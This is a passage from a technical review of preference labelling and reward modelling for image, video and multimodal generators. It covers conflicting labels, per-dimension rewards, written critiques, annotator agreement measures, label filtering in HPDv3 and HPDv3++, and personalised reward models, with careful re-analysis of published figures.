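Jang and colleagues come closest to testing how conflicts between labels affect a policy. They took human choices from Pick-a-Pic and added labels from four automatic scorers for aesthetics, text-image similarity and overall preference. Only 18% of the pairs had no conflict among these labels. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, on equally large sets of pairs with and without conflicts.

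During training, the paper's own method gives the generator a separate label for each dimension on which two images were compared, for example "win" for aesthetics and "lose" for the match with the prompt. Each pair appears in both directions, with the labels reversed. After training, the generator receives "win" for every dimension. The table gives the share of prompts for which an automatic judge preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's.

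| Method and training pairs | Average of six judges | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| DPO, only pairs with conflicts | 59.0% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Conditional method, random pairs | 81.1% | 82.9% | 57.6% |
| Conditional method, only pairs with conflicts | 77.0% | 74.0% | 56.0% |

Conflicts clearly weakened plain DPO, and conditioning on the outcome for each dimension recovered most of the loss. The results are less conclusive about human labels, because automatic scorers supplied the dimension labels and no people judged the images. Four of the six judges were the same scorers, so a generator trained on their labels had an advantage. ImageReward, a judge that supplied no labels, shows the same pattern, but CLIP, which measures the match between image and text, favoured plain DPO over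 the conditional method.

The paper also reports that plain DPO learned aesthetics backwards, because it agreed with the aesthetic label on only 35% of the pairs where that label and the human choice disagreed. But on the other 65% of these pairs, DPO agreed with the human choice, which is what it was supposed to learn.

### When coarse labels do better

Fine-grained feedback can also produce worse reward models than coarse feedback for the same budget, as *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) found in some image-generation settings. In controlled settings, where the relevant attributes were known, fine-grained feedback was more useful.

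A simple calculation shows how both results can occur. A developer who can afford 30,000 judgements could buy overall labels for 30,000 pairs, or labels on four dimensions for 7,500. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more accurate image overall, but 90% recognise it as more accurate when asked about accuracy alone. The distance from 50% is four times as large in the second case, so showing the difference equally clearly takes at least 16 times as many overall labels. Having a quarter as many pairs is then a good trade. If the overall preference is already 90 to 10, the separate question adds nothing to the signal and the developer has lost three quarters of the pairs. (The real cost may be lower than four judgements per pair, since annotators only have to look at the images once.)

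The calculation assumes that the developer asked about the right attributes. If people care about something that none of the dimensions covers, such as whether a picture is funny, the separate labels miss it, while an overall label still partly reflects it.

Dimensions also overlap. If the label for a second dimension matches the first in 90% of pairs, it adds less than half the information of an independent label. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) measured this overlap by having raters judge the same image pairs on six attributes and on overall quality. Judgements of composition (the correct arrangement of objects) correlated strongly with judgements of whether the right objects were present. Anatomical faults correlated only weakly with other visible artifacts.

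Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the right objects. For the cups, this would mean that many people choose the more attractive image and hardly penalise the missing cup. However, the correlation would also be low if both images in most pairs contained the right objects, because the attribute would then rarely distinguish them. The same person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a good first impression may also have raised several at once and made the attributes look more closely related than they are.

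Overlap between questions makes learned weights harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues fitted the weights for VisionReward, some came out negative, even though a "yes" to each question was associated with being preferred. An image with very clear details almost always has clear details too, so the regression can give one of these questions too much weight and correct for it with a negative weight on the other. They set negative weights to zero and refitted the rest until the values settled. Accuracy stayed high, but each question's weight still depends on which similar questions are on the list.

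Some dimensions are also harder to judge consistently. EditReward's annotators agreed more on instruction following (0.67) than on visual quality (0.60), where 1 is perfect agreement. Parthasarathy and colleagues found lower agreement on style and artifacts than on other attributes, which they explain by the many pairs where raters marked style and artifacts as not relevant.

Reward models show a similar difference. OneReward's model predicted the human choice in filled areas with 84% accuracy for the match with the prompt and 72% for aesthetics. Gong and colleagues suggest that the underlying model is better at relating text to images because of its earlier training. Inconsistent labels would also lower accuracy for aesthetics, since no model can reliably predict choices that raters wouldn't repeat. More training data may help a model that judges aesthetics poorly, but it can't raise the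 limit that disagreement among raters puts on accuracy.

### Combining dimensions into one reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. In the cups example, A is labelled more accurate and B more beautiful, but those labels don't determine which image a generator should imitate. VisionReward derives the weights from overall preferences, which again reflect the average rater. A developer can also set the weights by hand, giving accuracy more weight in a tool for technical drawings and less in one for posters. Developers can make that choice after annotation has finished only if the dimensions were labelled separately.

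With any weighted sum, a policy can offset a loss on one dimension with a larger gain on another. If the weights are equal, an image that gains two points for beauty and loses one for accuracy gets a higher reward. An easy dimension can therefore dominate training. To prevent this, Jang and colleagues normally hide some of the wins and losses at random during training. Without that step, the trained generator scored higher with the aesthetic judge in 96% of cases but with CLIP in only 49%, so the match with the prompt was no better than before training.

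Gong and colleagues average the rewards for all dimensions of a task, but limit how far each can go. With P for the predicted chance that the new image beats one from the original model on a given dimension, the loss is

loss = max(0, λ − P)

Once P exceeds λ for a dimension, that dimension no longer affects the policy, and training continues on the rest. In a study with 40 participants, 69% of the resulting editor's filled images were usable, compared with 52% for the best competitor. But its score for style consistency ranked third among five products for filling images and last for extending them. The study doesn't give separate scores for the model before training, so the weakness may have existed before it.

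A stricter rule is to train only on pairs where one output is at least as good on every dimension. Xu and colleagues tested this with CogVideoX-5B, a video generator, using VisionReward to choose about 5,000 pairs. When they chose pairs by total reward alone, the preferred output was worse on at least one dimension in 28% of them. DPO on these pairs raised the average reward from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.73 to 1.70. With the stricter rule, the average reward rose to 4.57 and the prompt score to 1.77. Because they used VisionReward both to choose the pairs and to score the results, the experiment shows that the rule protects the weaker dimensions as VisionReward measures them.

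Applying the rule more finely didn't help. The average reward was 4.54 when one video had to be at least as good on each of the 20 aspects, and 4.51, the same as for plain DPO, when it had to be at least as good on every question. Few pairs meet such strict conditions, so the researchers had to accept smaller differences in total reward to find 5,000 of them. The resulting pairs were more consistent but less informative. The rule also excludes every pair like the two cup images, and those are the pairs that could teach a generator to be both accurate and attractive.

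Even when a combined reward improves the overall result, a developer needs separate scores to see what has changed. Wu and colleagues used EditReward to select 20,000 of 46,000 training examples for Step1X-Edit, an image editor. GPT-4o judged the edits on a scale from 0 to 10. The editor's overall score rose from 6.44 to 7.09 after training on the selected examples, compared with 6.78 after training on the full set. The gain over the original editor came entirely from instruction following, which rose from 7.13 to 7.85. Visual quality, which counted for half of the reward used to select the examples, fell from 7.00 to 6.93.

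## Written reasons and critiques

A score for each dimension shows how an annotator judged an output, but not why. If an edited picture gets the lowest score for instruction following, the editing model may have changed the wrong object or nothing at all. A written reason distinguishes these cases, but the losses described so far accept only choices, grades and numbers. To learn from a written reason, a model has to generate it, take it as input or act on it.

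### From a short reason to a score

MM-RLHF's annotators wrote reasons for their scores and rankings. Zhang and colleagues used these to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

The annotators' reasons were accurate but short. For the description of the horses with the invented farmer, a reason might be "Invents a farmer." Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each reason into a fuller critique, with strict instructions to add nothing speculative. The expanded version might be "The answer says that a farmer is filling a trough. There is no farmer in the photograph, so this part is false."

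The reward model has two output layers, one for text and one for a score. The text layer learns to reproduce the critique token by token:

critique loss = −[log P(c_1) + log P(c_2) + …]

P(c_t) is the probability that the model gives to the critique's t-th token after reading the question, the image, the answer and the critique up to that point. The score layer uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique as an additional input:

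scoring loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l))

Here x is the question with its image, y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected answers, and c_w and c_l are their critiques. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

During training, the score layer takes the expanded human critiques as input, a technique called teacher forcing, so that it does not learn from the poor critiques the model writes early on. In use, there is no human critique, so the model writes its own and bases the score on that. Each critique covers a single answer, so the model can score an answer without comparing it to another.

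With teacher forcing, the score layer can learn to rank the pair from the critique alone, without using the image, because a critique that calls part of an answer false already indicates which answer lost. If the model later writes that the invented farmer is accurate, its score layer has not been trained to discount a mistaken critique.

### What the critiques contribute

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the reward model on their test set of 170 pairs, using accuracy and ACC+, the strict measure for whole questions. The category scores are consistent with a total of 46 questions, six about safety and ten in each of the other four categories. The table includes standard errors, calculated as if all pairs were independent.

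| Version | Accuracy | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Trained on the annotators' own reasons | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |
| Trained on expanded reasons | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| Human reasons also supplied at test time | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |

The 0.50 in the first row is probably a mistake in the preprint. According to the category scores, the model without critiques got 8 multiple-choice questions, 4 long-answer, 6 short-answer, 2 safety and 6 video questions entirely right. That makes 26 of 46, or 0.57. The same calculation reproduces the printed total for all seven other models in the comparison. If 0.57 is correct, the annotators' own reasons didn't improve the strict measure, and the gain from expanded reasons is 11 points instead of 17.

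Even the gain in ordinary accuracy is uncertain. Pairs from the same question share answers, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors are about 1.5 times those in the table. The rise from 0.75 to 0.85 is then only about one and a half standard errors. The comparison is somewhat more reliable if the versions tend to fail on the same pairs, but five more correct questions out of 46 is still weak evidence.

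The improvement came mostly from long answers. With expanded reasons, the model got all 10 long-answer questions entirely right, up from 4 without critiques, and 8 of the 10 video questions, up from 6. It got one fewer entirely right in each of the other three categories. This makes sense because a long description contains many statements to check before scoring, while a one-word answer offers little to criticise.

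It is less clear why expanding the reasons should help. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the longer critiques contain no new information about what people prefer. They may help because they give the model more text to learn from and more intermediate steps before the score. GPT-4o may also have added observations of its own. Training another version on critiques that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the annotators' reasons would show how much those reasons contributed.

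Zhang and colleagues take the 0.93 in the last row as evidence that the quality of the critique is crucial. But the supplied reasons come from the same annotation as the ranking that the test counts as correct, so they may reveal the answer. For example, a model that reads "Invents a farmer" can score the response without looking at the photograph. The result shows that the score layer can turn a person's verdict into a number, but it may overstate how well a better critic would do without knowing that verdict.

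Safety is an exception. Accuracy on safety questions was 0.69 both without critiques and with human reasons. The version with human reasons failed six questions on the strict measure, five of them about safety. Perhaps several refusals of a harmful request were nearly equally good, so a reason such as "safe and polite" would fit all of them. It's hard to tell with only six safety questions.

The researchers also tried scoring each answer several times with different critiques and averaging the results. Accuracy fell, and they attribute the drop to occasional inaccurate critiques. One inaccurate critique can outweigh several accurate ones because the scores have no fixed range. For example, scores of 2, 2 and −5 average to −0.33, even though two of the three critiques were favourable. A median would be less sensitive to such errors.

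The finished reward model beat GPT-4o on this test set, but on VL-RewardBench, which other researchers built, it averaged 50.2% over three categories and GPT-4o averaged 62.4%. The first test set comes from the same dataset as the training data, so part of the model's lead there may come from having trained on the same annotators' judgments and the same types of question.

### When explanations lower accuracy

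The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference, the text-only dataset with graded preferences, also explained each choice in writing. Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns more from these explanations than from the preferences. Their model read a prompt and two answers, then wrote an explanation that ended by stating which answer was better. All versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter model and learned from the same comparisons.

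| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench overall | Difficult conversations | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation and conclusion | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Conclusion only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A score, with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

Training on explanations gave a lower overall score than training on the choice alone, and both scored below the ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. They also consider choosing between two answers harder than scoring each one separately.

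The plain text loss may be part of the problem because it weights every token equally. In an explanation of 50 tokens, the token that identifies the better answer is only 2% of the text, and much of the rest is wording that another annotator would have chosen differently. Including up to three explanations of each comparison instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. This fits the account above, since varied explanations make it harder for the model to learn one person's phrasing. Nearly all of the gain was on difficult conversations, the category closest to the training data. Of the two categories in the table, this was also the only one where full explanations did better than the bare choice.

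MM-RLHF's reward model avoids some of these difficulties. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss as a separate term, so the label doesn't compete with the explanation inside a single text loss. GPT-4o also made its critiques more uniform. The annotators' own reasons helped little in MM-RLHF either, so the two projects disagree less than their headline results suggest. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons, with free-form explanations, and that a larger dataset or more structured guidance could change the outcome.

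Explanations also make scoring slower. A conventional reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token, whereas a written comparison can require generating hundreds. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models that explain their choices mainly as an aid to people who make the final decision.

### Using a critique to revise an answer

A reason can also guide the model towards a better answer. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected "language feedback" for this purpose. The feedback consists of a critique of a response and suggestions for improving it, and came from both human annotators and AI models. The dataset has 200,000 entries across text, images, audio and video, with responses from 27 models.

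Ji and colleagues introduced the feedback because annotators often disagreed once a task involved more than text. To measure the effect, they had 10 annotators compare 100 pairs for each of eight tasks. The table gives the agreement for five of the tasks.

| Task | Without language feedback | With language feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer to a text question | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text answer about an image | 62.5% | 70.5% |
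| Text answer about a video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Image from a prompt | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Video from a prompt | 60.8% | 65.8% |

With written feedback, annotator agreement rose by at least 5 points on every task with images, video or audio, but by less than 1 point on text alone. Describing a fault may make annotators look more closely. But if they read feedback from another person or an AI model, they may agree partly because they followed the same text.

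A rough calculation shows what the increase would be worth. Suppose that the percentages give how often two annotators agree, and that each annotator independently picks the better output with probability q. Then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For answers about images, agreement of 62.5% implies a q of 75%, and 70.5% implies 82%. The value of a label relative to a clean one, (1 − 2e)², rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If language feedback is used only to improve labels, it is therefore worth collecting if it raises the cost of a comparison by less than 64%. Writing a critique and suggestions could easily cost more than that, so most of the feedback's value would have to come from using the text in training.

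Ji and colleagues used written feedback to build preference pairs in two steps. They first trained a feedback model to comment on a response to a question, using the same kind of text loss as for MM-RLHF's critiques. The model being aligned then answered new questions and revised its answers based on the feedback model's comments. Ji and colleagues paired each revised answer, as the chosen output, with the original, as the rejected one.

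Models' revised outputs won most comparisons against the initial model's only when the revisions used the feedback model. For answers about images, the win rate was 44.8% without the feedback model and 57.8% with it. For generated images, it rose from 33.4% to 56.9%.

In a test of answers about images, plain DPO lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.0 to 88.2, while DPO on the revised pairs raised it to 97.4. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 7.9 points from plain DPO and 9.9 from the revised pairs. Ji and colleagues report an average improvement 5.83 times that of the baseline, but such ratios become very large when the baseline hardly improves. On detailed questions about videos, for instance, plain DPO added 0.02 points and the revised pairs added 0.28, 14 times as much.

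The revised pairs also had the advantage of containing the trained model's own answers, while the dataset's pairs came from many models. The experiments with corrected answers suggested that DPO benefits from a model's own outputs, so the improvement may not be due to the language feedback alone. A fairer baseline would have people choose between two answers from the model being trained.

### Criteria stated before the judgement

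Annotators usually write their reasons after choosing an output. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a criterion before the judgement, and the preferred output is the one that meets it better. The criterion can be any sentence, so developers don't need a fixed list of dimensions.

The reward model receives the criterion c as part of its input, and the loss is otherwise the ordinary one:

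loss = −log σ(r(c, x, y_w) − r(c, x, y_l))

In the earlier example, the accurate but dull image of three cups is preferred under the criterion "The number of objects must be exact", and the attractive image with only two is preferred under "I want something to hang on my wall." As with named dimensions, the two labels don't conflict. A reward model that has learned to follow written criteria in general can also apply criteria that weren't in its training data.

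For their benchmark, Jin and colleagues collected 3,725 pairs covering nine tasks, including video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled each pair, with ties allowed. They discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

The training set is far larger than the benchmark. It contains 248,000 general preference pairs, mostly from existing datasets, and 69,000 pairs with criteria. GPT-4o wrote these criteria, unlike the benchmark's, which humans wrote. For each existing pair it was given, GPT-4o described a preference that one of the two outputs would satisfy, and three other AI models checked whether the label was consistent with that preference.

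With ties included, training on the full dataset raised the accuracy of the base model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, from 46.7% to 65.4%. On the seven tasks without audio, the trained reward model averaged 64.8%, compared with 66.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models tested. The trained model's accuracy with ties is slightly inflated because Jin and colleagues counted a tie whenever two scores were close enough, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

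Jin and colleagues also trained a version without the 69,000 pairs with criteria:

| Task | Before training | General pairs only | With criteria added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer to a text question | 61.4% | 54.9% | 75.3% |
| Text answer about an image | 51.9% | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| Image from a prompt | 47.4% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| Video from a prompt | 39.7% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| All nine tasks | 46.7% | 58.7% | 65.4% |

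On text questions, training on general preference pairs made the model worse at applying a stated criterion. This supports the paper's argument that ordinary labels build one fixed idea of quality into a reward model. Adding criteria more than made up for the loss. The version without criteria also had 22% fewer pairs, but less data alone wouldn't explain why it did worse than the untrained model. For generated images, the criteria made no clear difference, although 17,000 of the added pairs concerned images. Perhaps a general impression of quality already agrees with most of the criteria people wrote for images, or perhaps GPT-4o's image criteria were poorer.

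### Learning to reason from labels alone

More recent reward models often write out their reasoning without human-written reasons to imitate. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on ordinary preference pairs. The model compares two outputs in writing and names the better one. It receives a reward if its choice matches the label, and usually another if its text follows the required format.

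Suppose the model writes four comparisons of the same pair, and three end with the labelled answer. Their accuracy rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, averaging 0.75. GRPO, a common training method, makes the three above-average comparisons more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the accuracy rewards don't favour any of them, so the model learns only from pairs it gets right in some comparisons and wrong in others.

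Jin and colleagues trained such a model on 10,000 pairs, about 3% of their dataset, without using reasoning from a larger model. Its accuracy on their benchmark, with ties included, rose from 55.8% to 60.2%. Their conventional reward model scored higher, but it started from a different model and was trained on over 30 times as much data, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning* that multimodal preference labels are scarce while text-only ones are plentiful. They therefore first trained a reward model to reason about 400,000 text-only pairs, then used caption-based data, which represents images in words, and finished with a limited number of multimodal pairs. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench, which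 covers generated images. The method required no additional multimodal labels. In a comparison of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, larger models benefited more from the text-only stage.

These results reduce the need for written reasons, but the labels must still be reliable. Flipping 25% of the labels at random halves the reward advantage of careful reasoning over careless reasoning. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong output, training will reinforce reasoning that justifies that output.

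The reward also doesn't check the reasoning. With only two options, a comparison that misdescribes both images still has about an even chance of naming the right one, and when it does, training reinforces the false description along with the choice. Measuring preference accuracy can't reveal this problem either. *MM-Critic* (2025) notes that earlier multimodal benchmarks, including VL-RewardBench, mainly test the choice between two answers, and it adds a separate score for the written critique.

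## Whether the labels can be trusted

A reward model that learns to reason from labels alone can only be as reliable as those labels. Researchers usually check labels by asking several people to judge the same outputs and measuring how often they agree. The agreement rate is hard to interpret because people sometimes disagree for reasons other than mistakes.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose ten people compare the two pixel-art spaceships and split six to four. Some of them may have been careless. Ma and colleagues report average response times of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds for two example pairs from HPDv3, but the fastest annotators answered in about one second, which leaves little time to read a prompt and look at two images. Careless choices are label noise, because the same people would often choose differently if they looked again. They are the easiest problem to deal with, since random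 mistakes average out over enough votes.

Unclear instructions can also lead careful annotators to disagree. Under HPDv3's guideline, annotators should choose an image based on detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together, and not only on the match between text and image. The guideline doesn't specify how much each dimension counts, so one annotator can choose the more accurate image of a ship and another the prettier one, and both have followed it. Collecting more votes would only show which interpretation of the guideline is most common among annotators.

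A more specific rule can settle such cases. Under the HPDv3++ guidelines, severe structural errors matter more than a slightly artificial look, and an image with a collapsed body can never be the best one. Annotators who follow this rule will agree more often, but their labels will also reflect the developer's priorities.

Finally, two people who understand the task and look carefully may still disagree because they have different tastes or different values, for instance about how cautious an answer on medicines should be. Neither label is wrong, and more care or clearer wording would not make the two people agree.

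Researchers can partly separate these causes. If they show the same person the same pair a week later, careless choices will often change, but choices based on settled tastes mostly won't. If disagreement shrinks when they ask about prompt match and beauty separately, annotators had probably weighed the two differently. Most published agreement figures come from asking different people once each, so they mix all three causes.

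### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It can look high when one label is simply very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

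Suppose two annotators decide whether each of ten image edits succeeded. They give the same verdict on eight and disagree on two, so raw agreement is 80%. Alpha depends on what the eight shared verdicts were:

| Both say "success" | Both say "failure" | They disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 edits | 0 edits | 2 edits | 80% | −0.06 |
| 4 edits | 4 edits | 2 edits | 80% | 0.62 |

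In the first row, 18 of the 20 ratings are "success", so two ratings drawn at random would differ in 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19), or 19%, of cases. The annotators disagreed in 20% of cases, so they did no better than chance. In the second row, they also disagreed twice, but random ratings would differ 53% of the time, so they agreed much more often than chance.

For ratings on a scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 1 against a 4 counts more than a 3 against a 4. Wu and colleagues used this version for EditReward's four-point scores and got 0.668 for instruction following and 0.597 for visual quality. They also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance but weights all disagreements equally. Kappa was much lower, at 0.40 and 0.31, which suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

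Wu and colleagues say these values confirm high reliability. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, however, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. The alpha for instruction following barely reaches 0.667, and the alpha for visual quality is below it.

The figures are also weak evidence that any single training label is reliable. Only one annotator scored each edit in the training data, according to the paper's appendix. Alpha needs at least two ratings of the same item, so the training-data value presumably comes from a sample that several people rated. Three experts scored every edit in the benchmark, so its labels are more dependable.

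Wu and colleagues take the lower alpha for visual quality as proof that it is more subjective. They may be right, but alpha doesn't show why annotators disagree. Their guideline combines plausible shadows, freedom from artifacts and general appeal in one visual quality score, and annotators may have weighed these differently. Alpha also falls when the outputs are of similar quality, because it compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement between ratings paired at random, which is then smaller.

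### HPDv3's entry test and repeated votes

HPDv3 has one of the most demanding annotation procedures of any large image dataset. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge a pool of 600 image pairs for the entry test. To pass, candidate annotators must match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs.

Someone who guesses would pass this test only 0.6% of the time, so it keeps out most careless workers. It also selects for taste, because a careful person who agrees with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass 12% of the time, while one who agrees on 90% would pass 96%. The annotators who pass are therefore likely to share the artists' taste, and each other's, more than the general public does.

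HPDv3 has 9 to 19 votes on each pair. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for these votes, against 59.9% for the earlier HPDv2, and conclude that HPDv3 is better constructed. They describe convergence only as agreement among annotators. It probably means the chance that two annotators agree, because if it meant the share who sided with the majority, ten people clicking at random would average 62%, which is above HPDv2's figure. On that reading, for a choice between two images in random order, alpha is about twice the raw agreement minus one, or 0.53 for HPDv3 and 0.20 for HPDv2.

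The increase is large, but the two datasets contain different pairs. HPDv3 combines high-quality photographs with images from both recent and much older generators, and it is easy to choose between a good photograph and an old generator's image. Having HPDv3's annotators judge a sample of HPDv2's pairs would separate the effect of better annotators from the effect of easier pairs.

### Training on pairs that people agree about

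Ma and colleagues didn't use all of these judgements. The paper says in one place that annotators had to reach 90% agreement, and in another that only pairs with a confidence above 95% were used for training. The two thresholds may apply to different steps, but the paper doesn't explain how they are related.

It is also unclear how they calculated confidence. It doesn't seem to be the share of matching votes, since one of the paper's examples has 8 matching votes out of 9 (89%) and a confidence of 0.98. The examples also list a "capability" score for some annotators, so the calculation may give more weight to annotators with a good record.

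The 95% threshold covers less than half of the data that trained HPSv3, the reward model:

| Source | Training pairs | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| New HPDv3 comparisons | 652,000 | Confidence of at least 0.95 |
| HPDv2 | 250,000 | Random draw from pairs that a filtering model accepted |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | Random sample |
| ImageRewardDB | 120,000 | Random sample |
| Midjourney | 150,000 | Users' own choices |

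A strict agreement threshold removes most careless labels, but it also changes which comparisons remain. If nine annotators must all agree, a pair on which 90% of people prefer the same image passes 39% of the time, while a pair on which people split 60 to 40 passes 1% of the time. The dataset keeps many obvious comparisons but loses almost all of the close ones, including those where people's tastes differ.

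The few close pairs that pass get the same label as the obvious ones, even though their nine votes agreed only by chance. This matters more for choosing between two good images than for rejecting bad ones, and developers need to make that choice once their generator has improved.

### A loss that allows for uncertainty

Some training pairs still have doubtful labels, especially those from public services. HPSv3 handles them with the uncertainty-aware loss that Wu and colleagues later extended to EditReward's two dimensions. With μ for an image's predicted mean score and s for its standard deviation, the predicted preference is approximately

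P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + π(s_A² + s_B²)/8))

If both standard deviations are zero, this is the plain Bradley-Terry probability. The table shows how larger standard deviations change the prediction and the loss for an image whose mean score is 3 higher than the other image's.

| Standard deviation of each score | Predicted preference | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label contradicts |
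|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.21 | 1.68 |

A wide distribution roughly halves the loss on a label that contradicts the scores but increases the loss on every label that agrees with them. It lowers the total loss only if more than about 10% of the labels on such pairs contradict the scores. Training therefore favors predicting high uncertainty for images that people judge inconsistently and low uncertainty elsewhere.

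A plain reward model could also predict 81% by reducing the gap between the two scores to 1.47, but lowering the better image's score would change the prediction for every other comparison with that image. The separate standard deviation lets the model represent uncertainty about an image without lowering its score. But carelessness and differences of taste both widen the distribution, so the prediction doesn't show which made the labels inconsistent.

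Ma and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both losses. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. It rose by 0.7 points on the ImageRewardDB test set and 0.1 points on the HPDv2 test set. The gain was largest on Pick-a-Pic, where such a loss should help most because each label is one user's choice and nobody removed the doubtful ones. The other gains are small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

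### When models overrule people

The successor dataset, HPDv3++, relies on AI models to find bad labels. According to the appendix of *HPSv3++*, annotators saw six images for each prompt and picked the best and the worst, once for how well the images followed the prompt and once for aesthetics. Each best–worst pair became a preference pair. If the six images were indistinguishable on one dimension, the researchers dropped them for that dimension. Group leaders then inspected the results, and technical staff checked samples.

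Two automatic judges, the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B and HPSv3, then compared every pair. The researchers discarded a label if both judges disagreed with the annotator. This filtering and the removal of poor prompts and duplicates reduced the text-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000.

*HPSv3++* calls the rule conservative and says that it removes obvious errors. The paper gives only the combined loss, 34% for text following and 29% for aesthetics, so the judges' share is unknown. If the judges caused all of the text-following loss, each of them rejected at least 34% of those labels. That would be surprising, because people should make few mistakes when comparing the best and worst of six images.

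HPSv3 later agreed with 73.3% of the text-following labels in the final test set. If the whole 34% had been pairs that HPSv3 got wrong and the judges removed, HPSv3 would have agreed with only 48% of the original labels. The same calculation gives 53% for aesthetics. These rough calculations suggest that either the removal of prompts and duplicates accounts for much of the reduction, or one of the two judges performed close to chance.

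Whether the rejected labels were errors depends on how well the judges can assess the data. In text data, Liu and colleagues improved a reward model by adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed, so most of the original labels were probably wrong. There is less reason to think the labels rejected in HPDv3++ were wrong, because HPSv3 was one of the judges, and the dataset was built because HPSv3 misjudges the kind of images it contains, those from newer generators.

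The annotators also had instructions to look for faults that models tend to miss, such as broken body structure, repeated background patterns and wrong gaze direction. *HPSv3++* lists subtle structural errors and highly repetitive patterns among the faults its new reward model may miss. If both judges overlook a misplaced elbow and prefer the image that contains it, the rule discards the label of the annotator who noticed. Such labels are rare and valuable because they can teach a new model what existing models get wrong. Having new annotators judge a sample of the rejected pairs, without seeing the original labels, would show roughly how many such labels the filter removed.

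The researchers apparently filtered the test set too. Its 4,465 text-following pairs and the 91,003 training pairs add up to the filtered total of about 95,000, and the aesthetic pairs add up in the same way. The test therefore contains no pair on which both judges contradicted the annotator. This favours HPSv3 most, because the filter removed only pairs that HPSv3 got wrong. It also favours the new reward model, HPSv3++, which started from a version of HPSv3 built on a smaller Qwen3-VL model. If the filter removed 10% of the pairs and HPSv3++ would have ordered 30% of those correctly, its accuracy would fall from 88.1% to about 82% on an unfiltered test.

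A separate user study avoids this problem. Twelve people compared images that two versions of the generator Qwen-Image produced for 100 prompts. One version was trained with HPSv3 as its reward model and the other with HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. The new data and training method evidently produced a better reward model, but the study didn't include a version of HPSv3++ trained on the unfiltered labels, so it doesn't show whether the filter helped.

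### Keeping individual taste

PAMELA, a dataset of 5,077 images with about 70,000 ratings, keeps the disagreement between raters that unanimous votes and automatic filters are meant to remove. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had 15 people rate each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", and recorded who gave each rating along with details such as age and nationality. Each of the roughly 200 participants rated 365 images on average, enough to show a pattern in each person's ratings.

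The reward model predicts how much a particular person will like an image. Its inputs are the image, the prompt, a description of the person and a set of numbers, learned from the person's ratings, that represents their taste. For a new user, the model compares their ratings of 15 images with the preferences of existing users and combines the numbers of the five most similar users.

For users who were not in the training data, the new model ordered 66.3% of image pairs as the person did, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user. The two-point difference reflects both the new model's use of information about the user and its training on ratings of images from the same generators as the test images. Comparing it with a version trained on the same ratings without user information would separate the two effects.

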